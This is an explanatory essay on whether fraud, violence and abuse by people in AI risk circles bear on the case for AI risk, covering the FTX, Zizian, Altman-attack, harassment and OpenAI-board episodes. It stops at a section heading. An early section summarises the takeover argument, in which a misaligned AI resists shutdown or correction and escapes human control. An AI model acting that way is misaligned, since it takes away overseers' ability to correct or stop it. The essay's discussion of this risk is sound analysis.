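# Whether misconduct by AI risk advocates undercuts the case for prioritizing AI risk

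## The dispute, the claims and the people

Several people who warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, or who paid for such warnings, have since become notorious for other reasons. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a large donor to the cause, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud. Prosecutors have charged people on the fringes of the same circles with violent crimes. Critics take this record as a reason to doubt the warnings. Defenders answer that the character of the people giving the warnings does not affect whether AI is dangerous. Misconduct here means fraud, violence, abuse, deception or serious recklessness. It does not include odd beliefs or unconventional households, though critics often mention these as well.

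### Autumn 2026

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported for the Associated Press that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are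 gambling with our lives*.

Coxon expected people to suspect a publicity stunt and denied that it was one. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety so far, but worried that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners. These details make it easier to believe that he meant what he wrote, but they have much less to do with whether he was right.

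US officials hit back within a week, though they were not responding only to Coxon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called for the industry to "pace" AI development, and chip stocks fell sharply. According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), the fall in the market prompted President Trump to begin posting that AI risk was a hoax. The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most beneficial ways to give and work, and it has become a major funder of AI safety research. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian", and that the former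 White House AI adviser David Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" lobbying for regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also found the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already mocked "defective altruism" earlier in the year, while Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models.

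The officials' complaints, at least the ones that reporters quoted, concern ideology, regulation and the race with China, and hardly touch on fraud or violence. Other critics, several of them well to the left of the administration, bring up the misconduct. In *The Nation*, Futrelle mocks the Trump campaign and then argues that the movement's real excesses are worse than its gloom about AI, using Bankman-Fried as the example. This kind of argument dates back at least to Bankman-Fried's sentencing in 2024, when the philosopher Leif Wenar published an essay in *Wired* whose subtitle proposed to "put his ruinous philosophy on trial" too (quoted in Schliesser 2024, *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*). Scharpf (2026) was still making it in December 2026, in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, prompted by the fact that Anthropic's shares began trading on the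 Nasdaq on 19 November, the same day Netflix released a drama series about the FTX fraud.

The public already seemed worried. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, published in *Fortune*, Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called that outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The pollsters questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. Their answers are not evidence about what future machines will do. Nolan and Forlini suggest that anti-AI feeling has grown since the official campaign began, but the poll cannot show that because its fieldwork overlapped with the campaign's first days.

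### What the warning says

The slogans rest on the catastrophe claim, a factual claim that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing or permanently disempowering much of humanity. Someone who puts that chance at 3% and expects everything to turn out fine still accepts the claim.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasoning, which goes roughly like this. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, so such a system may pursue something its makers did not intend, much as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. Whatever its goal, the system will get further if it keeps running, gathers resources and keeps that goal unchanged. A system with the wrong goal will therefore tend to resist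 anyone who tries to switch it off or correct it. If it is also much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in other systems, perhaps because it has been improving its own design, people may be unable to stop it.

Swoboda and colleagues also describe a second route to disaster, in which people use AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens. Most of the argument concerns the first route, in which AI escapes human control, and many informed people reject it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and doubts that a truly superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

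The priority case combines the catastrophe claim with the value judgments and practical premises needed to conclude that reducing the risk deserves unusual effort, such as that the loss would be bad enough and that work done now could make it less likely. Someone might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and still donate to malaria nets because they think nobody knows how to lower that chance. Nick Clegg, speaking as a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention. His view is partly about the size of the future risk and partly about what to work on first.

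### Effective altruists, rationalists and others

Effective altruism (EA) began with global poverty. Nolan and Forlini trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. An older source is the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone would ruin a pair of shoes to pull a drowning child from a pond, and that people in rich countries can save a child at similar cost by donating. Singer still puts work on global poverty first in his reply to the Pentagon, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He points to the $1.4 billion that donors have directed through the charity evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives, and he treats AI as one cause among several.

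AI nonetheless takes up a good deal of the movement's money and talent. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many adherents went to work on safety at the leading AI companies. One source of this interest is longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. The case for prioritizing AI risk doesn't depend on longtermism, because a catastrophe in the next ten years would kill people who are already alive.

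The rationalist community is a network around the website LessWrong that aims for clearer reasoning, and it was an early source of AI risk arguments. It has no pledge and no particular interest in charity, but it shares many members, ideas and social circles with EA. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, written nine days after Coxon's resignation, treats the two groups and longtermism as overlapping communities. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Coxon spent his formative years among rationalists in London. The post describes much of their thinking as absurd and says their prominence among people who fear AI "gives me a lot of pause".

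Many of the people who make the catastrophe claim belong to neither group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject through decades of research on neural networks, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians, philanthropists and civil society figures signed a 2023 public statement on extinction risk, along with technology executives. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Some people are harder to classify. Scribner cites reporting that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, yet neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

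A scandal inside EA involves some AI risk advocates directly, some by association and some hardly at all. The arguments are harder to separate from EA and the rationalist community than the people are, since someone who has never met a rationalist may still have learned the case for AI risk from a book that a rationalist influenced.

### Credence and likelihood ratio

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a credence above 0.1. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the reply more shocking than the resignation.

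A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone in an office without windows has a credence of 0.2 that it is raining, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague walks in with a dripping umbrella. The chance of seeing that might be 60% if it is raining and 3% if it is dry, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, so the credence in rain rises to about 0.83.

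Now suppose that, instead of seeing the umbrella, the office worker learns that the colleague has been padding expense claims. That news is about as likely on a wet day as on a dry one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the credence in rain should stay at 0.2. Suppose next that the colleague has also announced that it is raining, and there is no umbrella to look at. The cheating is still not evidence about the weather, but it is a reason to give the announcement a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than an honest colleague's would have.

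### Three questions and five positions

People who argue about Coxon, Bankman-Fried and EA tend to conflate three questions: whether the danger from AI is real, whether it deserves priority over other uses of money and talent, and whether anyone should trust these particular people to deal with it.

A person can distrust the people involved in AI and still take its risks seriously. Coxon thinks the danger is real and does not trust the companies to manage it. Talking Points Memo distrusts the rationalists and effective altruists but warns that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine" (ERL is its label for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism). Scharpf accuses the movement's rich adherents of using charity to launder their reputations, but her complaint that this excuses "existential risk" suggests she doesn't think the risk is imaginary. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The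 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have held both views.

Defenders also blur the questions. Singer argues that the movement has saved more lives than its critics have, and that it was warning a decade ago about AI systems that would not do what people wanted. A record of correct predictions is relevant to whether to believe the next one. Saving lives from malaria is some evidence of the donors' sincerity and competence in another field, but inferring from good deeds that a claim about AI is true needs as much scrutiny as inferring from bad deeds that it is false.

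Five positions have emerged on what the misconduct shows:

- Conduct has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because the evidence and arguments are open to inspection and are exactly as good as they were before anyone committed a crime.
- Misconduct makes the advocates' word worth less, so anyone who believed in the danger partly on their say-so should now believe in it less.
- Misconduct exposes faulty reasoning, since the habits of thought that led clever people into fraud or violence may also have led them to their conclusions about AI.
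- A worldview that leads people to reckless acts is probably wrong, a charge that the philosopher Alice Crary (2024) prepares when she says that the longtermist concern with extinction "might justify almost any means, however terrible".
- The danger may be real, but other people should handle it.

Most of these positions are compatible. Someone could discount what the advocates say, suspect the reasoning behind it, and still want a public agency to take over the problem in case they are right. The sharpest conflict is over the catastrophe claim, between people who think the misconduct is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1) and people who think it is evidence against the claim (a ratio below 1).

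## The main cases of misconduct and how they relate to AI risk beliefs

Critics who cite the advocates' conduct usually have one of five episodes in mind: the FTX fraud, the deaths that police link to a group called the Zizians, the petrol-bomb attack aimed at OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, press reports of sexual harassment and coercive groups, and the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. These have little in common beyond the social world around them, and lumping them together hides what each could be evidence of. They fall roughly into four kinds:

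- Wrongs done to advance the cause, where the wrongdoer meant to reduce the danger from AI or to do good on a large scale.
- Wrongs done by believers for other motives, such as money or a private quarrel.
- Abuse enabled by the community's structure, where the way people live, work and hand out jobs gives abusers an opening or discourages complaints.
- Contested judgment calls, where informed people disagree about whether anyone did wrong at all.

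FTX is the largest case and also the hardest to place.

### The FTX fraud

Bankman-Fried controlled FTX, where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a hedge fund. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), he promised customers that their funds would be secure and used only for trading on FTX. He then moved money to Alameda for other uses. An appeals court later wrote that he had treated FTX "as his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. FTX collapsed in November 2022. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

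A Manhattan jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, after three of his former deputies had pleaded guilty and testified against him. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and said he had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand. Kaplan rejected his request for a new trial on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June three appeals judges unanimously upheld the conviction and called the evidence "conservatively stated, robust", Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) reports. In September he appealed to the Supreme Court, where he is also challenging an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals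 His Conviction To the US Supreme Court* (2026). He has applied for a presidential pardon too, but American Banker's *Convicted FTX founder Bankman-Fried asks for Trump pardon* reports that Trump suggested in January that he would not grant one. As things stand, Bankman-Fried becomes eligible for release in 2044.

Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that his investments were sound and customers would have got their money back. Some did do very well. The crypto critic Molly White points out that FTX's stake in Anthropic proved lucrative after the collapse and substantially helped to fund repayments to customers. The appeals judges rejected this defence, citing a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, *Kousisis v. United States*, under which a person commits fraud by using a material lie to get someone's money, even without intending the victim to lose anything. On that reasoning, Bankman-Fried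 defrauded his customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

Sam Bankman-Fried had close ties to the AI safety cause. As a student he met William MacAskill, who encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away, which effective altruists call earning to give. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which made grants to protect humanity's long-term future and listed AI among its main interests. By September the fund had committed roughly $160 million across all its causes. FTX also gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later organised the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. Bankman-Fried's companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

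The Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its staff's credences about AI, including arguments that persuaded them the danger was much smaller than they thought. A fund interested only in spreading alarm would have had no reason to make that offer. The staff resigned when FTX collapsed, before awarding any of the prizes.

These sums were large for AI safety but small compared with the fraud. Even if all $160 million had come from customers' deposits, it would have been only 2% of what they lost. Prosecutors said Sam Bankman-Fried took customers' money to cover losses at Alameda.

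The best evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's principles played some part in the fraud comes from Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who ran Alameda. She testified that he described himself as a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much overall well-being they produce, and that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework. She also testified that he would be happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. This reasoning relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the present world is worth 1 and a destroyed world is worth 0, a half chance of 2.1 has an expected value of 1.05, so someone maximizing expected value would flip. Most people who use expected value to choose a charity would refuse the bet, and many would say it shows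 a flaw in maximizing expected value without limits.

Other evidence points to more ordinary ambition. A few days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in private messages she published in *Vox*, that a good deal of his talk about ethics had been a front. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong but made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Either a calculating utilitarian or someone who just wanted money and influence might make such a bet.

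The case therefore falls somewhere between wrongdoing to advance a cause and wrongdoing by a believer for other motives. If the wrong was done for a cause, that cause was doing good in general, with AI safety as one beneficiary. Ellison's testimony concerns his attitude to risk and to moral rules. It is much more relevant to his action-guiding worldview (the ethical and strategic outlook that some advocates add to the catastrophe claim) than to the catastrophe claim itself.

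### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small, loosely connected group around Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz. VTDigger (2026) describes them as an offshoot of the rationalist movement whose reported beliefs centre on veganism and on preventing harm from AI. News reports usually link them to six deaths. That figure is easy to misread as six murders by the group, when two of the dead were its own associates:

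- In November 2022, prosecutors say, tenants in Vallejo, California, attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, during a dispute over unpaid rent. Lind survived, and shot dead one of the tenants, Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors treated his shooting as self-defence and charged two other tenants over the attack and over her death.
- On 31 December 2022 someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder and conspiracy.
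- In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with the murder and alleged that he killed Lind to stop him testifying about the earlier attack.
- Three days later a traffic stop in Coventry, Vermont, ended in a shootout that killed David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a passenger in the car. Federal prosecutors charged the other occupant, Teresa Youngblut, with murder.

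The cases have moved slowly. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent homicide* (2026) reported in July that the defence for Youngblut, who could face the death penalty, was still asking for evidence after 18 months and that the court had set no hearing. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial as other associates derail murder case* (2026) reported in January that other associates had derailed a separate murder case across the country.

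Michelle Zajko has been in jail in Maryland since February 2025 on gun, drug and trespassing charges. She also faces a federal charge of lying to buy guns. Prosecutors say she gave one of them to Youngblut and that it was used to kill Maland. She denies killing her parents. "My friends and I are being described as like Satan's lapdogs", she wrote in a letter quoted in WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native, says she did not kill her parents*. Tanner Rouse, the Pennsylvania prosecutor, told reporters that he had no "smoking gun" but was certain she had been in the house and had arranged the deaths. He believes she did not act alone but has not identified anyone else.

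The charges reported against LaSota concern guns, drugs and trespassing, not the killings. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that LaSota would act as her own lawyer in the federal gun case.

LaSota had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work on AI safety, and attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that taught the rationalist community's methods of reasoning. LaSota later fell out with CFAR, and in 2019 LaSota and three others, wearing masks and robes, were arrested after blocking the entrance to a venue where CFAR was holding a reunion. By the time of the killings, LaSota's followers were bitter opponents of the main rationalist organisations, and some rationalists had published warnings about them.

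The killings themselves have little apparent connection to AI. None of the four victims from outside the group worked on it. If the prosecutors are right about Lind, his death grew out of a quarrel over rent and a coming trial. Rouse said that the motive for the Zajko killings was difficult to establish, and VTDigger notes that it is unclear what Youngblut was doing in Vermont when the shooting happened. On present evidence, then, the Zizians believed in AI risk but did wrong for other motives. Those beliefs may still have contributed indirectly, by bringing the group together and persuading its members that they lived at a time when ordinary rules no longer applied, but the charges don't depend on this.

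### The attack aimed at Sam Altman

The link between belief and violence is much clearer in the attack on Altman's house in San Francisco. According to federal prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the house early on 10 April 2026, setting fire to an outside gate but injuring nobody. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there.

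Prosecutors say that he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's coming extinction from AI and advocated killing the executives of AI companies. They brought federal charges over the device, and state charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer said that he had been in the middle of a mental health crisis. The allegations are unproven, but if the document is his, he was trying to advance the cause as he understood it, which would explain his alleged actions better than money or a personal grudge.

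He followed the debate but held no position in it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, confirmed that he had posted in its public chat forum, said he had never had a role in the organisation, and condemned the attack. Killing one chief executive would not bring closer the international treaty that PauseAI says it wants, and would probably set it back by making the whole movement look dangerous.

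Critics reply that violence is a foreseeable result of telling people that a few companies are about to kill everyone. They often cite a 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, which argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. Yudkowsky was writing about states enforcing an agreement, and he has said repeatedly that violence by individuals would be wrong and useless. The critics are still partly right, because a movement with a very large audience will reach a few unstable people, who may not take in careful distinctions between lawful force and murder. This is a real drawback of spreading the warning, whether or not the warning is true, and anyone working out how best to reduce AI risk has to take it into account.

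### Sexual harassment and coercive groups

Two magazine investigations in early 2023 described a different kind of harm. Charlotte Alter's *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better. These Women Say It Has a Toxic Culture of Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, published in *Time* in February, drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people close to them. Seven women told Alter that men in the movement had harassed, coerced or assaulted them. One said an influential figure had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she then discovered that she would be staying in his home, where he told her that he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

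The women blamed both particular men and the way the community worked. Most of its members were men. Colleagues shared houses and dated each other, often in polyamorous relationships (ones with several partners by agreement), and the same small circle controlled jobs and grants. The man a woman complained about might be a friend of her landlord and sit on the committee deciding her funding. The women complained that men with power over their careers pressed them to take part in polyamory.

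The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and employs staff to handle complaints, said it was horrified by the allegations and that dealing with harmful behaviour was a core part of its work. It said it had already acted in some of the cases, for instance by barring men from its events. Later that month a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre, publicly acknowledged that he was the man in the account of the job interview, apologised and resigned from the board. His acknowledgement is stronger confirmation than most of the other accounts have, since the women were often anonymous and few of the cases went to court.

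Ellen Huet's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, which Bloomberg published in March 2023, deals more directly with AI. Eight women told Huet about sexual misconduct in the Bay Area's overlapping rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety circles, and said people there had often played it down. Huet also described people who had severe mental breakdowns after years among colleagues who constantly talked about the end of the world. One was a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky founded.

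CFAR's own record partly supports this account. In 2018, former partners of a man active in the community accused him of abuse. A panel that advised on such complaints had earlier taken his side. CFAR later barred him from its events and published an apology for its handling of the matter. CFAR deserves credit for putting both the failure and the correction on record, although it acted only after his accusers had gone public.

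Huet's reporting suggests that belief in an approaching catastrophe made the abuse easier to excuse. If a man's research might help to save everyone alive, losing him could look worse than one woman's distress, and complaining about him could look selfish. People in churches, hospitals and university laboratories also protect gifted colleagues for the sake of the work, but the reason to do so seems stronger when the work is supposed to save the world. The belief affected what other people were willing to overlook, so these cases count as abuse enabled by the community's structure. Nothing in either investigation suggests that the men harassed anyone in order to make AI safer. Interviews with people who had come forward could not show whether such abuse is more common in this community than in other professions.

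### The removal of Altman by OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that a doomsday ideology had nearly destroyed a company worth more than $80 billion.

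On that account, belief in AI risk led the board to act recklessly. The directors gave different reasons. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in a later lawsuit that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever was not an effective altruist. But he had also changed sides within days of the vote and called for Altman's return, so his evidence is mixed.

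The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the removal. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the board had an interest in how the summary presented the events because it had just reinstated Altman. Even so, the finding is evidence against the claim that board members ousted Altman because they feared an AI catastrophe.

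Much of the criticism is about competence. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, had not prepared Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and seem not to have expected the revolt. People who think the directors were right to act can agree with all of that. Bad preparation is a different failing from deception or abuse, and this case is a contested judgment call because people disagree about which side misbehaved.

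### Why the kind of misconduct matters

Like the padded expense claims in the rain example, these cases don't bear directly on whether the catastrophe claim is true. Whether or not it is, Alameda would have lost its money and the Zizians would have fallen out with their landlord. The cases can matter only as evidence about the reliability of the people who make the claim, and the kinds of misconduct differ in how they bear on that.

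Deception for the sake of the cause should worry listeners most. Someone who would lie to customers to raise money for good causes might also exaggerate a danger if he thought the fear would do a lot of good. If both Ellison's account of Bankman-Fried's ethics is right and other advocates share those ethics, their claims about AI deserve less trust than they seemed to. But Bankman-Fried paid for AI safety work and did none of the research, so very few people can have believed in the danger because he said so. His money might have tilted the field towards researchers who shared his fears, but the Future Fund lasted only nine months, and the main arguments were in print years before it opened.

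If the allegations are true, the attack on Altman's house was also an attempt to advance the cause. But the attacker's conduct suggests that he was sincere, because people don't usually risk decades in prison over a danger they have made up. The attack casts no doubt on the sincerity of the people he had been reading, but it does call into question his judgment, and perhaps the judgment of those who speak to a mass audience about extinction without thinking about who is listening.

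Misconduct is even weaker evidence against the case for prioritizing AI risk when believers acted for reasons other than their beliefs about it. It is a reason to trust the wrongdoer less, but not a reason to distrust their colleagues unless there is reason to think they are similar. For example, the rationalist organisations had broken with LaSota years before most of the deaths.

Abuse enabled by the community's structure may be more informative than fraud or murder, because it concerns how a whole group treats unwelcome news. Suppose three researchers each say that AI is dangerous, and each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views separately, the ratios multiply to 8, which would raise a credence of 0.2 to 0.67. If they live together, depend on the same funders and know that they will lose friends and work if they dissent, the second and third statements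 may add almost nothing. The combined ratio then stays near 2, and the credence rises only to 0.33. Reports that people kept quiet about harassment for fear of losing jobs or housing are some evidence that they might also keep quiet about doubts. They are not proof, because rationalists plainly enjoy arguing about AI, and a group can do that while handling harassment complaints badly. The harassment reports also involve people closer to those who produce the arguments than the FTX and Zizian cases do, because some of the accused men worked in research or helped decide who got hired.

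The OpenAI affair can't be weighed without deciding who was at fault, and the two sides don't divide neatly into believers and sceptics of AI risk. Some of the directors feared AI, and Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Whether the directors were reckless or Altman misled them, the misconduct would involve people who had feared or warned about AI.

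## The view that conduct has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous

Someone can accept every charge in that record and still think AI is just as dangerous. Whether people can keep control of a machine much more capable than they are depends on how the machine works, how its makers trained it and what safeguards they put around it. Bankman-Fried's conviction changed none of those things. If a future system would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, it would do so regardless of whether the first person to predict this was honest.

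The clearest example comes from mathematics. In 1917 the French mathematician André Bloch killed his brother, uncle and aunt. He spent the rest of his life in an asylum, where he proved a theorem about functions of complex numbers that still carries his name. Mathematicians don't have to trust Bloch to use his theorem, because anyone with the training can check the proof for mistakes.

An audience can judge an argument by checking whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows, but the weight of testimony depends on the competence and honesty of the person giving it. If Bloch had told the police that he saw a stranger leaving the house, they would have been right to ask whether he was a reliable witness.

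People who think conduct is irrelevant to AI risk believe the case for worry can be checked much like a theorem. One of its premises is that a system with almost any goal will make more progress toward it if it keeps running. A reader can look for counterexamples without knowing who first proposed this premise, and researchers can test it on current systems.

People can accept the same claim with or without relying on testimony. A newspaper reader who adopts Hubinger's 10% figure because Hubinger works on alignment relies on his testimony, but a colleague who knows the same experiments and independently reaches a similar figure does not.

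The claim that no fraud changes the facts needs one qualification, because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on the people who build it. Some of the executives building AI have also warned about its dangers. Executives who deceive their boards or regulators may also skip the tests that would have caught a dangerous system. Misconduct by these executives would therefore be a reason to think catastrophe more likely, though critics usually treat it as a reason to think catastrophe less likely.

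### The ad hominem and genetic fallacies

An ad hominem argument attacks a claim by pointing to facts about the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes three versions that logicians commonly treat as mistakes:

- The abusive version rejects a view because of its holder's bad character or record. Police once arrested Thompson for hunting without a licence, so her plan for the wetlands must be bad.
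- The circumstantial version alleges self-interest. Factory owners produced these pollution studies, so the studies must be wrong.
- The *tu quoque* ("you too") version rejects advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. The neighbour who recommends exercise never takes any.

All three forms of ad hominem argument appear in debates about AI. "Bankman-Fried believed it, and he was a crook" is abusive. "The companies warn of doom to push up their share prices" is circumstantial. "If Anthropic's staff were really frightened, they wouldn't be building it" is a *tu quoque*. Each might be a reason to look harder at the warning, but the warning could still be true.

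John Locke, who made the phrase "ad hominem" famous in 1690, used it differently, to mean pressing a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". For example, one might tell a donor who believes in maximizing expected value that he ought to accept Bankman-Fried's coin flip. Locke didn't call this a fallacy. He thought it could show that an opponent was inconsistent, or win a concession, without bringing anyone closer to the truth. In his view, only arguments from "the foundations of knowledge and probability" could bring people closer to the truth.

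Locke was just as wary of appeals to eminent people, which he thought worked by making disagreement seem immodest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably didn't want people to ignore experts altogether, since he seems to have been thinking more of social rank than of knowledge. Still, anyone who applied his standard strictly would disregard both Geoffrey Hinton's prizes and Bankman-Fried's conviction when judging whether AI is dangerous.

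According to Longaker's *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, Locke objected on ethical grounds to one kind of personal attack, guilt by association, in his public debates about religious toleration because it threatened a tolerant "republic of letters". This objection is separate from the complaint that such attacks are bad logic. If every AI researcher has to answer for the Zizians, whom most of them never met, some will stop discussing AI risk in public, and everyone else will have fewer arguments to examine.

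The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses it alongside the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone discovers an idea and what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists have other evidence for the ring, so the dream is no reason to accept or reject it.

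Many people first came across the case for AI risk on a rationalist blog, or through a programme paid for with a cryptocurrency fortune. How they discovered the idea becomes relevant if someone looks for a justification and finds only that they have heard it often from people they liked. That person should be less confident, though the idea may still be right and other people may have good grounds for it.

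### Walton's exceptions

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who spent much of his career studying when personal attacks are fair, wrote in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012) that the ad hominem argument is "not always fallacious". *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* divides such arguments into fallacious ones, reasonable ones, and weak ones that lack enough support but involve no trick. Used properly, they attack an arguer's credibility to criticise her argument. Scientific American summarises his test by saying that criticism of character can be legitimate when it has some connection with the point at issue.

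Walton also turned the ad hominem argument into a scheme, and his *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) treats it formally. In the scheme's basic form, a critic says that a person has a bad character and concludes that nobody should accept that person's argument. Walton responds with critical questions, which ask whether the accusation is true, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the critic is saying that the person's argument is worthless whatever else supports it or only that the person's backing should add less to it.

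A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, so his misconduct is not in serious doubt. How much his character matters depends on what he was asking people to believe. Customers had to rely on it when he told them their deposits were safe, because they couldn't look inside Alameda. But hardly anyone took his word on whether a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, so his character matters very little to that question. His crimes support only the conclusion that his backing should count for less.

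Defenders of the view can agree with all of this. Walton's fair cases are those where the audience relies on the speaker's credibility, and the defenders say that nobody needs to rely on it to judge whether AI is dangerous.

### The reply after FTX

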